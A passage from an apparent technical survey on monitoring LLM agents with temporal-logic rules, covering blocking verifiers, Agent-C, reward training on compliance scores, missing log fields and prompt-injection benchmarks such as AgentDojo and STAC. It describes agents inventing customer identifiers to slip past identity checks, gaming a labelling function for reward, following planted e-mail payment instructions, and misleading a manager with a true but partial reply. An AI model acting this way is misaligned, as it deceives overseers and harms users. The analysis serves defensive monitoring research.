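The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the two levels used different simulators and different sets of tasks. The plans covered 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, which carries out symbolic actions without detailed physics. The runs covered 120 short tasks and 91 long ones in AI2-THOR, which simulates objects and movement in more detail. The run scores also depend on the controllers and the simulator, not only on the language model. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

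Zhan and colleagues conclude that a model has to interpret safety rules accurately before it can plan safely. Across all the models they tested, those that translated rules better also wrote safer plans. But small models did badly at both, so general ability could explain much of this pattern. The pattern also didn't hold in the simulated runs, where GPT-5 was the safest of the four models in the table despite having the worst translations and plans.

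Agents that received camera images broke fewer rules. GPT-5 completed the task without breaking a rule in 42.8% of runs with images, compared with 30.8% with text descriptions. Gemma-3-27B had the highest safety rate, obeying the rules in 77.3% of its runs, but it completed the task in only 30.5%. The published rates imply that it obeyed the rules in about 89% of the runs where it failed the task and about 51% of those where it succeeded. An agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to break a rule, so part of Gemma-3-27B's safety rate is probably vacuous.

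### Blocking calls that break a rule

An oracle can also check each call before it runs. The program adds the proposed call to the trace and blocks the call if the new trace would be a bad prefix of some rule. It checks rules about what must eventually happen only at the end of the run.

Elkoussy and Perez used the runs described above to compare two forms of blocking. In block-and-warn, the agent gets a warning and may try something else. If it immediately repeats exactly the same call, the program treats this as deliberate and lets the call through. In soft-block, the program ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

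| Model | Compliance: no blocking | Warnings | Forced stops | Correct answers: no blocking | Warnings | Forced stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
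| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |

Warnings raised compliance for five of the seven models, though some of this gain is automatic, since a call that never runs can't put the trace out of order. Warnings also lowered accuracy for five models. Elkoussy and Perez report that accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points on average, but this comes entirely from large gains by Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

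The results by layer suggest why warnings can hurt. With warnings, the order of the whole sequence improved for every model, but the exact arguments got worse for all except DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate rose from 15.3% to 66.4% on the whole-sequence checks but fell from 96.1% to 76.2% on exact arguments. It had been getting correct answers in its own order, and the warnings may have disrupted its calculations.

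Elkoussy and Perez write that forced stops were the worst setting for four of the seven models, but their detailed results show three models when ranked by compliance and five when ranked by correct answers. An agent can't correct a mistake after the program has ended its run. In a real system, a forced stop could also leave a transaction half finished. If the program stops the payment agent after it transfers the money but before it files the invoice, another run might pay the supplier again.

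With warnings, the program recorded about 135,000 violations before the calls ran, roughly 70% of them by Gemma-4-26B. The agents almost always responded by changing the call, but the new call was not necessarily correct, and Gemma-4-26B got slightly fewer answers right than it had without warnings. A company that blocks forbidden calls should therefore also log the attempts to see how the agent behaves, since the completed calls measure how well the agent and the filter work together.

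### Safe success and the verifier tax

Blocking an unsafe action is useful to a company only if the agent can still finish the job some other way. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) studied this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline and an online shop, and another language model plays the customer. The agent succeeds if the final state of the database matches the correct one.

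Sah and colleagues split the success rate into the safe success rate and an unsafe success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completes correctly but with at least one violation. If the payment agent handles 100 invoices and pays 70 correctly, but skips approval for 30 of those 70, its success rate is 70%, its safe success rate is 40% and its unsafe success rate is 30%.

They compared three designs:

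- a plain agent whose tool calls run immediately;
- an agent with separate planning, acting and verifying stages, whose verifier has only general guidance;
- the same agent with the company's safety rules added to the verifier's instructions.

Each design ran the 165 tasks three times with each of two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, for a total of 2,970 runs across all designs. A script then searched the logs for violations, such as changing an order before confirming the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit consent, or making up data.

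Dantas and colleagues cite this study, in which the verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings. Agents rarely recovered after a block. GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of the simpler tasks in which the verifier had intervened, and in complex shop tasks the figure was close to zero. Many of the remaining violations involved invented customer identifiers, which let the agent get past the identity check. Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra conversation and computation, while Dantas and colleagues use it for the gap between blocked actions and safe successes. Agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with the verifier.

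The study used a language model as the verifier, not a temporal-logic monitor, so the result doesn't measure what a monitor would do. The same model proposed and verified the actions, so the verifier may have made the same mistakes as the agent. After three rejected attempts in one turn, the system let the last proposal through. The script counted any resulting violation, but a strict filter would have prevented it.

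The 94% is also ambiguous. In the abstract it is the share of forbidden actions that the verifier intercepted, but in the introduction it is the share of runs in which the verifier intercepted at least one. The share of runs could be high even if many forbidden actions got through, because the verifier might stop one in a run and miss the next.

Small models often fail these tasks without a verifier, so a low safe success rate doesn't by itself show that the verifier caused the failures. The finding also comes from this single study, and Dantas and colleagues give the evidence their lowest grade for certainty.

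### What does 100% conformance mean?

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a much better result on the same benchmark. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that their system, Agent-C, made every tested agent follow the specified rules in every run. Under one rule, the agent may look up an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

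Agent-C works as follows:

1. The language model drafts a tool call.
2. Agent-C looks up any facts the rules need, such as who owns the order.
3. A solver determines whether any continuation of the trace with this call could satisfy the rules.
4. If so, the call runs. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

If all the attempts fail, Agent-C records an error instead of letting the last call through. The check on the order's owner also blocks calls that use an invented identifier, because the database won't list that customer as the owner.

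Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules, so their "utility" is a safe success rate under another name. These are the results for ordinary customers of the online shop:

| Model | Runs that obeyed the rules, without Agent-C | Safe success without Agent-C | Safe success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
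| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Enforcement therefore doesn't always reduce safe success, and can increase it several times over for small models. Agent-C and the verifiers of Sah and colleagues differ in too many ways, including the models and the rules, to say which difference matters most.

An agent can obey every rule and still leave many tasks unfinished. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed the rules in 70% of runs without Agent-C and 100% with it, but the share of all runs that both obeyed the rules and completed the task rose only from 42.0% to 43.5%. The share that obeyed the rules without completing the task therefore about doubled, from 28% to 56.5%.

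The abstract lists this model's conformance without Agent-C as 77.4%, which matches a combined rate for ordinary tasks and a small set in which customers try to make the agent break a rule. On the 17 such rule-breaking tasks in the online shop, the model obeyed the rules only 23.5% of the time. The benefit of enforcement therefore depends heavily on how many customers try to cheat.

The 100% score follows largely from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never outputs a call that would make the rules impossible to satisfy, so a lower score would have meant a bug or a failed assumption. The proof covers the rules as developers wrote them in Agent-C's language, not the English policy behind them. It also depends on the functions that developers supply to look up facts, and on no other process changing the data between the check and the agent's action. If a second program cancels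 an order just after Agent-C checks it, the agent may act on out-of-date information.

The guarantee is weaker for rules about what must happen later, because Agent-C can block a call but can't force the model to make one. If the agent ends its run without making a required call, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, and the proof that complete runs comply doesn't apply.

The record of customer consent is another weak point. The airline and shop policies require the customer's explicit agreement before certain changes, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool whose only effect is to record that agreement. A rule can require the agent to call this tool before changing a booking. But if the agent calls it without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule, and the violation goes undetected unless something else checks the conversation.

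### Training on the oracle's score

Blocking leaves the model itself unchanged. Elkoussy and Perez also used their compliance score to train one, Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters. The reward for each run was:

R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d)

C is the compliance score and d is the distance to the reference trace. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. The model produced 16 runs for each of 300 short training tasks. Training then made the model more likely to repeat the choices from runs with above-average rewards.

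| Test | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark, 360 tasks | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Two patterns left out of training, 39 tasks | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Familiar patterns with new tool names, 39 tasks | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

The model also improved on patterns and tool names that were new to it, so it hadn't simply memorised names or sequences of calls. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Before training, the model often cycled through the tools without making progress, and each repetition could break more rules, so part of the gain comes from no longer making pointless calls. But accuracy also rose on the tasks with new patterns, where the number of calls hardly changed.

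Elkoussy and Perez consider the result on one template the best evidence that the skill transfers, because nothing in the training tasks resembled that template. Accuracy on it rose from 13.3% to 46.7%. If the 360 tasks are divided equally among the twelve templates, that is a rise from 4 to 14 correct answers out of 30.

Some tasks didn't improve. The model never solved the template that combines nested loops with branching, before or after training. On a simpler nested-loop task, its score fell after training from six of seven correct answers to one of seven. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the untrained model had passed almost vacuously, because its very short traces broke few rules. That could explain its high compliance, but not its six correct answers.

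The experiment used one small model. It rewarded compliance, correct answers and closeness to the reference trace together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the temporal rules. A reward for correct answers alone might have produced some of the same behavior.

### What does the score measure after training?

Training an agent on an oracle doesn't make the oracle less accurate at evaluating its formula. A trace with an unapproved transfer breaks the payment rule whether or not the agent was trained on that rule. A language-model judge is more vulnerable, because an agent trained on its scores could learn to write persuasive explanations instead of behaving better. A formula has a similar weakness if a language model labels its propositions, as in TRAC, since the agent can learn to write text that the model mislabels.

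Training can change how much a good score reveals about the behaviour the company wanted. Suppose the labelling function for the payment agent wrongly labels the sentence "I will pay this as approved" as a manager's approval, and the untrained agent writes this sentence in 2% of its runs and then pays at once. The error hides few violations at first. But if training uses groups of 16 independent runs per invoice, about 28% of the groups will contain at least one such run. Such a run receives the full reward, while runs in which the agent waits for a manager who never replies receive less. Training then makes the sentence more common, so measured compliance and the number of unapproved payments both rise.

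A rule that is too weak can have the same effect. If the formula accepts an old approval for a new invoice, an agent that reuses approvals finishes faster and still counts as compliant. Before training, the agent might do this only occasionally, by accident, but training can make it routine if the reward also favours finished tasks.

Elkoussy and Perez argue that their model didn't exploit the score in this way, because compliance, correct answers and closeness to the reference trace all rose together. An agent that had learned to comply by producing nearly empty traces would not have answered more tasks correctly. This is good evidence against that trick, but all three measures were part of the reward, so their rise is weak evidence about behaviour that none of them covers. The tests with new patterns and tool names also used the same six layers of rules as the training.

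A tester can get more independent evidence by keeping some measurements out of the reward. For the payment agent, these could include a rule that training never used, a second labelling function built differently, and a comparison of the bank's records with the manager's own list of approvals. If compliance with the trained rule rises from 60% to 95% but the manager's list still covers only 60% of the payments, the agent has learned to satisfy the labelling function rather than to wait for approval. Once developers use the manager's list to choose between versions of the agent, they are selecting for agreement with that list too, so the next test needs a measurement they haven't used.

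## What if the log omits what the rule mentions?

A monitor can check a rule about approvals only on a trace that records them. If the payment agent's log contains transfers but no approvals, *approved* is false at every step, and the monitor reports every transfer as a violation of G (*transfer* → O *approved*). If the log contains approvals but no transfers, every run passes. The errors are reversed for the rule that the agent must pay every approved invoice, G (*approved* → F *transfer*). Every run passes if the log omits approvals, and every approved invoice looks unpaid if it omits transfers. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) notes that when a system loses events, a monitor that treats the incomplete log as complete can miss violations or report false ones.

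### Five rules on stored runs

In their comparison of MonPoly with other monitors, Kekatos and colleagues mainly used runs that other researchers had stored, and ran no agents themselves. Most of the runs came from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks in which agents do everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising a calendar, and some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions. The other main source was STAC, a set of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads up to a harmful one.

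Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval at some earlier point in the run before a risky action. The rules covered:

- destroying something, such as deleting a file or cancelling a booking;
- removing a protection, such as disabling an alarm;
- moving money;
- sending data out;
- operating a device or changing a setting.

The deletion rule, G (*destructive* → O *approved*), has the same form as the payment rule. A program labelled the events by searching tool names for words such as "delete" for a destructive action and "confirm" for an approval.

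| Stored runs | Number of runs | Flagged by at least one rule |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,931 | 1,354 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo, no attack | 123 | 36 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 483 | 347 (71.8%) |

The false-alarm rate is 29.3%, with a wide 95% confidence interval (22.0% to 37.8%) because only 123 runs had no attack. STAC contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. Most of the STAC attacks that the rules missed end in an action outside the five groups, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar entry.

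The AgentDojo figures are for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. AgentDojo includes undefended runs from 22 models. Depending on the model, the rules flagged 48.4% to 91.7% of successful attacks and 16.7% to 34.8% of runs without an attack.

A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is very high if attacks are rare. If one run in 100 contained a successful attack, only about one in 42 flagged runs would. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using the general rules to choose which runs a person should review, and advise against using them to block actions.

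### Why a keyword list would give the same verdicts

None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o contains an approval. O *approved* is therefore false at every step, and G (*destructive* → O *approved*) reduces to G ¬*destructive*. The monitor flags every run that contains a destructive action, whatever came before it. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would give the same verdicts, so the 70.1% is not evidence that temporal reasoning helps detect attacks.

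The results for the four kinds of task fit this explanation:

| Kind of task | Successful attacks flagged | Runs without an attack flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Slack messages | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

A banking agent is meant to move money, which is also what attackers want it to do. In one of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the user asks the agent to pay a bill that the user has saved as a file. The agent pays it without any recorded approval, which breaks the rule. The monitor evaluates the formula correctly, but its alarm is useless because the user asked for this payment.

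The AgentDojo logs at first appeared to contain approvals because of a keyword error. The program searched for "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". It therefore counted as approvals 595 calls that invited users to Slack or removed them from it, and each one switched off all five rules for the rest of its run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and a similar error, the share of attacks flagged in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%.

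They also report that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful attacks, which would leave time to intervene. But because the rules react to any risky action, some of these early alarms may have been responses to the user's legitimate task that preceded the harmful call only by coincidence.

In STAC, 6 of the 483 runs contain a call that looks like an approval, so the past operator can make a difference in only a few runs. In one, the agent searches a database, reads an entry, calls a tool named confirm_for_deletion and then deletes the entry. The rule accepts this run because the confirm_for_deletion call comes before the deletion. But the tool's name doesn't show whether a person confirmed anything, and STAC classifies the run as an attack.

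### Two runs with the same calls

More informative data makes a better rule possible. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls in the same order:

| Call | Legitimate run | Attacked run |
|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | The inbox contains a supplier's invoice | The inbox contains a planted request to "pay the March difference" |
| get_transactions | The history includes payments to the supplier's account | The history is the same |
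| send_money | The agent pays the supplier's account | The agent pays an account that appears only in the e-mail |

If the log recorded only the names of the calls, the two traces would be identical, so any oracle would give them the same verdict. The general rule about money flags both, since neither contains an approval.

The traces differ once the log includes the account numbers. Let *known*(p) be true when the account data lists p as the sender or recipient of an earlier payment. The payee rule is then:

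G ∀p ( *transfer*(p) → O *known*(p) )

In both runs, the second call makes *known* true for the supplier's account. In the legitimate run, the transfer at the third step goes to that account, so it satisfies the rule. In the attacked run, the transfer goes to a different account. Nothing earlier in the trace makes *known* true for that account, so the monitor reports a violation.

The general money rule alone had flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of the runs without an attack. (The higher false-alarm rate for banking in the earlier table counts alarms from all five rules.) With the payee rule, false alarms fell to 24.0% and detection to 70.0%. A similar rule for e-mails, which flags messages to addresses that have not appeared in the user's contacts or calendar, lowered false alarms on office tasks from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

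The fall from 44.0% to 24.0% is a change from 11 to 6 of 25 runs, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. Kekatos and colleagues therefore pooled 700 attack-free banking runs from all the stored agents. In 75 of them, the general rule raised an alarm and the payee rule did not. The reverse could not happen, because the payee rule can fire only where the general rule also fires, so the extremely small p-value they report for this difference adds little. The size of the reduction matters more. It is about 11 percentage points in the pooled runs, and the median across the 22 undefended models is 8, so the 20-point reduction for GPT-4o is unusually large.

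Most alarms would still be false. If one banking run in 100 contained a successful attack, about 1.8% of the runs flagged by the general rule would contain one, compared with 2.9% under the payee rule. A legitimate first payment to a new supplier also breaks the payee rule. Replacing two of the five general rules with the payee and e-mail rules reduced false alarms across all four kinds of task only from 29.0% to 24.2%, because many harmless runs still broke one of the other three general rules.

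A short program that stores every account number it has seen could check the payee rule without temporal logic, as Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that a formula is easier to inspect and reuse, and that an existing monitor can evaluate it. The verdicts improve because the log includes the account numbers. A log that contains text from untrusted sources must be authenticated before any rule can rely on it.

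### Not recorded, or not possible?

Kekatos and colleagues also counted how many stored runs contained the information that rules about history need:

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Clock times | none | none |
| State before and after the action | none | none |
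| Whether the action is reversible | none | none |

If the log has no clock times, a monitor cannot check whether an approval is less than 24 hours old. This is why the earlier example about stale consent needed an invented log.

Better logging would supply the clock times but not the approvals in AgentDojo. Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone until it stops. The user has no chance to approve a proposed action, and none of the 68 tools in these runs prompts for approval. The 4.6% in the table therefore can't be answers to a proposed action, and may come from the wording of the original requests.

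STAC runs average 2.61 user messages, so they can contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found approval-like language in 6 runs when they searched the tool names and in 70 when they searched the user messages instead, or 39 under a stricter definition. The approval came before the harmful step, when it could have affected the rule's result, in only three runs. STAC attacks are designed so that the agent takes that step without going back to the user.

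For comparison, they searched 1,980 stored runs from τ-bench, whose policies require the user's agreement before certain changes. The simulated user writes an average of 7.08 messages per run. None of the benchmark's 26 tools records an approval, and none of AgentDojo's tools does either. But in 1,039 of the τ-bench runs (52.5%), the user gives permission in a message before the change. In all of these, the message answers a turn in which the agent wrote to the user without calling a tool, which is consistent with the agent proposing a change and the user confirming it.

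Only 88.7% of the runs contain a change, so the 52.5% figure means that the search found permission in about 59% of the runs that needed it. In the other 41%, the agent may have acted without asking, or the user may have agreed in words that the search missed. Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because someone would have to read the conversations to tell these cases apart.

τ-bench's own score doesn't settle the matter either. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, point out that an agent can return an item without the user's confirmation and still get full marks. They also describe a simulated user who approves a recommended lamp without checking its features, so a recorded "yes" doesn't show that the user understood the proposal.

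τ-bench does not contain attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on it. They suggest a new benchmark that combines its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks. On such runs, the rules about earlier approvals would sometimes be true and sometimes false for the same kind of action.

### When the answer is "unknown"

A missing approval can mean several things, and each calls for a different response:

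| Why the log contains no approval | Value of *approved* | Verdict on a transfer | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log records approvals, and the manager gave none | false | violated | the agent |
| The manager approves by telephone, and the log omits calls | unknown | unknown | the log |
| The test has nobody who could approve | false | violated | the test |

Ordinary monitors treat all three cases as false. In *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, Garg, Jia and Datta (2011) allow a statement in a log to be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks as much of a policy as it can and returns the rest. In one of their examples, a hospital may send a patient's health data to the patient's own doctor for treatment, or to anyone else if the patient has already consented. If the log shows that the recipient was not the patient's doctor but doesn't record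 whether the patient consented, the algorithm returns only the question of whether the patient had consented to this transmission. An auditor can then look for the consent form. The method resembles progression, except that the returned formula depends on missing information about the past as well as on future events.

*POLIMON* (2024) describes a monitor for events that arrive late or out of order. It also has a third value for gaps, and it gives a verdict of true or false only if that verdict would hold however the gaps were filled. Suppose the payment agent makes a transfer after a two-hour gap in its log. If the manager approved a payment before the gap, the rule G (*transfer* → O *approved*) holds for that transfer whatever happened during the gap. If the rest of the log contains no approval, the verdict is unknown. If the rule instead requires a fresh approval for each transfer, the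 verdict is unknown in both cases, because the agent could have used up the earlier approval during the gap.

These methods require knowing where the log has gaps. An approval that never happened leaves the same trace as one that nobody recorded, so the log also needs a record of which kinds of event it covers and during which periods.

### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for every event. Most correspond to rules that the payment agent might have to obey:

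| Fields | Example of their use |
|---|---|
| timestamp | Require an approval from the last 24 hours |
| actor, tool, action | Distinguish the manager's approval from the agent's own claim |
| object, recipient | Match an approval to an invoice and a payee |
| approval_id | Find the approval that covers a particular transfer |
| session_id | Group the events of one session |
| state_before, state_after | Distinguish an attempted transfer from a completed one |
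| source, trust_domain | Find out where an account number came from and whether to trust that source |

They argue that recording these fields takes little effort because the test program has all of them when the agent calls a tool. That is true of the timestamp, but state_after exists only after the call finishes, and someone has to decide which sources belong to which trust domain. The list also has no field for the amount, so a monitor may be unable to compare the approved sum with the sum paid.

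*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) covers approvals in more detail. It records who approved an action, what they saw on screen and when they approved it, and recommends a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records, also includes human approvals and state changes in its requirements for a common format.

Some agents in commercial use already log permission decisions. Anthropic's documentation describes an event that records the time, a sequence number, the tool's name, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and the source of that decision, which can be a user or a configuration setting. The labelling function should use the source, so that a call accepted automatically by a setting does not count as approved by a manager. The fields specific to this event identify the tool but not the payee or the amount, so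 they would be enough to check whether someone permitted transfers in general, but not whether someone permitted a particular one.

### Rules before log format

It is safer to write the rules before choosing the log format, because a tester who chooses the format first can check only the rules that happen to fit it. The tester can then go through each rule's propositions and work out what the log must record. For "no transfer to a payee without an approval of that payee in the last 24 hours", the log needs transfers, approvals, the payee for each and a reliable clock. The test also needs a real or simulated manager who can approve, refuse or fail to reply. If the simulated manager always approves at once, the log will contain plenty of approvals, but the test will show little about whether the agent waits for them.

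Legislators sometimes write a rule first and then require the log to record what it mentions. For remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, which applies to such systems from 2 December 2027, requires the log to identify the people who verified a match. This requirement refers to a separate provision on human verification. The article's list of minimum log contents does not include the time of the verification, so a company that wanted to check that verification came before any action on the match would have to record that time as well.

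New rules may also appear after the tests have finished, for instance after an accident. If the tester has kept the original messages alongside the labelled events, they can search the messages for what the labels omit, as in the search of STAC's user messages. But they won't find an approval if nobody could give one during the test.

To check whether a rule's condition on past events affects any verdict, the tester can delete every approval from a copy of the logs and rerun the monitor. No verdict would change on the AgentDojo runs. In the payment agent's logs, the compliant run should change from satisfied to violated. If no run does, the verdicts depend only on the transfers.

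## Which rules cannot be reduced to named states?

Some rules cannot be reduced to named states even when the log is complete, the formula is correct and the labelling function makes no mistakes. Suppose the manager is about to approve an invoice and asks the payment agent whether the company has paid this supplier before. It has, but to a different bank account, and a changed account number can be a sign of fraud.

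In one run the agent replies, "Yes, but to a different account." The manager rings the supplier to check, and then approves. In another run the agent replies, "Yes." This is true, but it misleads the manager, who approves at once. With four propositions, the two runs produce the same trace:

*asked*, *answered*, *approved*, *transfer*

The company forbids the agent to mislead the manager, so the frank run obeys the rule and the misleading run breaks it. No formula over these four propositions can express that rule. The labelling function produces a sequence of labels L(r) for each run r, and the monitor computes its verdict from L(r) alone. If L(r₁) = L(r₂), no formula can accept one run and reject the other. A more expressive logic or an ordinary program can't either if it reads only the labels.

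When the labelling function turns text into propositions, it loses the information needed to check a rule such as "never mislead the manager". The rule still fits the definition used by Alamdari and colleagues, who let the property under assessment be any function from a run's inputs and outputs to a verdict or a score.

A tester can measure how many errors this causes. Suppose people have read 50 runs that all have the trace above and judged 40 frank and 10 misleading. A formula must either accept all 50 and miss 10 violations, or reject all 50 and raise 40 false alarms, so it makes at least 10 errors. Adding the smaller of the two error counts for every distinct trace in the test set gives the fewest errors any formula over these propositions can make. This calculation is useful only if traces repeat. When runs are long, almost every trace is unique and the sum falls to zero, but a formula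 that achieved zero errors might fit only those runs.

### Meaning, intent and scope

Rules resist formalisation for several reasons, and each calls for different evidence:

| Rule | Why a formula about one run fails | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mislead the manager | Replies with different meanings get the same label | Someone who understands the reply and its context |
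| Do not deliberately hide a new account number | An oversight and a deliberate omission can leave identical logs | Evidence from outside the run |
| Stay within what the manager authorised | Nobody can list every unauthorised action in advance | A reading of the authorisation for each new kind of action |
| Pay within a day on average | An acceptable delay in one run depends on the delays in the others | Statistics over many runs |
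| Treat all suppliers equally | Each run can be acceptable by itself | Matched pairs of runs |

A person who reads both replies in full can usually tell which one is misleading. Intent is harder to judge, because the full text may be the same whether the agent overlooked the account number or hid it. In the medical-evacuation scenario of Kekatos and colleagues, an aircraft with a protective medical marking carries ammunition across the front line. Whether this is perfidy, a war crime, depends on intent, which in their view a monitor cannot establish. Their monitor refuses the crossing because of the aircraft's marking, cargo and position, without determining intent.

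Counterfactual rules have a similar problem. "The agent would have waited for approval even if nobody had been checking" is about a run that never happened. A tester can approximate it by removing every sign of supervision and running the agent again, which turns the rule into a comparison between runs. A difference would show that the signs of supervision affected the agent's behavior, but not why.

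When a rule's scope is open-ended, the list of propositions is never finished. Suppose the manager writes, "Settle the Alba account by Friday." This presumably covers the open invoice. It may or may not cover a disputed invoice, or splitting one payment into two to stay below a limit. An engineer can write a formula for each case once someone thinks of it, but the agent may still do something no one anticipated.

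### General rules on unsafe text

In their study of stored runs, Kekatos and colleagues tested how well general rules work when much of the harm is in the text. They applied their five rules about risky actions to R-Judge, a benchmark of 571 agent records labeled safe or unsafe. The rules flagged 71 of the 301 unsafe records (23.6%) and 44 of the 270 safe ones (16.3%).

An alarm is only weak evidence that a record is unsafe. About 62% of the flagged records were unsafe, compared with 53% of the whole collection. The flagging rate was about 7 percentage points higher for unsafe records than for safe ones, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 14.

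Kekatos and colleagues say the detection rate is low because most of the unsafe records involve leaks of private information, misinformation or unsafe advice, which leave no distinctive pattern of actions. This is plausible, but missing log fields may also contribute. Only 2 of the 571 records contain an explicit approval, so the rules again mostly checked for risky actions. Some of the 230 unsafe records that the rules missed might contain a forbidden order of events that would show up in a fuller log. Someone would have to read those records and sort them by cause to find out how many are unsafe only because of what the text means.

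About 29% of the STAC attack cases depend on harmful text or on how the agent trusts or filters the results of its tools. The rules flag such a case only if the agent also takes an action such as sending the text to someone. A rule against unapproved messages flags a fraudulent letter, but it would also flag an unapproved birthday card, because it doesn't check what the message says.

### A proxy for "supported by the evidence"

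An engineer who can't formalise a rule may formalise something close to it. Elkoussy and Perez did this for the rule that an agent's answer must be supported by what it found. They asked three language models 160 questions, such as where a particular function is defined, about 16 public Python projects. The models could list directories and read files. One version of the prompt told them to answer only from evidence they had retrieved, and otherwise to refuse. Elkoussy and Perez ran each setting twice, which gave 1,917 valid runs.

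The proxy rule was that every entity in the answer must have appeared in the result of some tool call:

∀e ( *in_answer*(e) → *in_tool_result*(e) )

An entity here is an identifier, a file path or a number. A program extracted the entities from the answer by pattern matching.

| Model | Prompt | Correct, satisfied the proxy | Incorrect, satisfied the proxy | Correct, failed the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
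| Qwen3.5-9B | ordinary | 3.4% | 48.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | strict | 4.1% | 50.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | strict | 0.3% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | ordinary | 0.0% | 1.6% | 48.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | strict | 3.4% | 9.7% | 44.7% |

A refusal contains no entities, so it satisfies the proxy vacuously. Elkoussy and Perez report that refusals account for most of the strict prompt's apparent improvement in the two larger models. Requiring at least one entity would stop refusals from passing, but it would also penalise an agent that honestly says it found nothing.

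The proxy also does not check how the entities are related. Suppose the agent reads one file that calls a function and another that defines it, then reports that the first file contains the definition. The wrong answer passes because the names of the file and the function have both appeared in tool results.

Larger models often gave correct answers that failed the proxy. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that these models recalled the answers from memory instead of looking them up. In support, they found that the share of correct answers under the ordinary prompt fell from 52% for popular projects to 24% for unpopular ones, which the models are less likely to have seen in training. They caution that popularity is confounded with project size and complexity. The proxy's strictness could also explain some of the failures, because a long answer fails if a single path or number in it is missing from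 the tool results.

Elkoussy and Perez then compared the proxy with a language-model judge, which read the whole run and decided whether the evidence supported every claim in the answer. The two agreed on 77.6% of runs. That sounds high, but both rejected most answers. The proxy accepted 20.9% and the judge 6.4%, so two raters accepting answers at random at these rates would already agree on about 75.4%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

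κ = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) ≈ 0.09

Elkoussy and Perez's published rates contradict their conclusion that the judge treats the proxy as a necessary but not sufficient condition. If the proxy were necessary, the judge would accept only answers that satisfied it, and the two would agree on 85.5% of runs. The rates instead imply that both accepted about 2.5% of the answers, the proxy alone about 18.5%, and the judge alone about 4%, so the proxy rejected more than half of the answers that the judge considered supported.

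The judge is also a language model, so it may be wrong in many of these cases, and there is no agreed standard for testing either model. *SoK* finds the same gap in automated fact-checking, where systems routinely generate justifications but nobody has defined when a justification is correct.

### Rules about several runs at once

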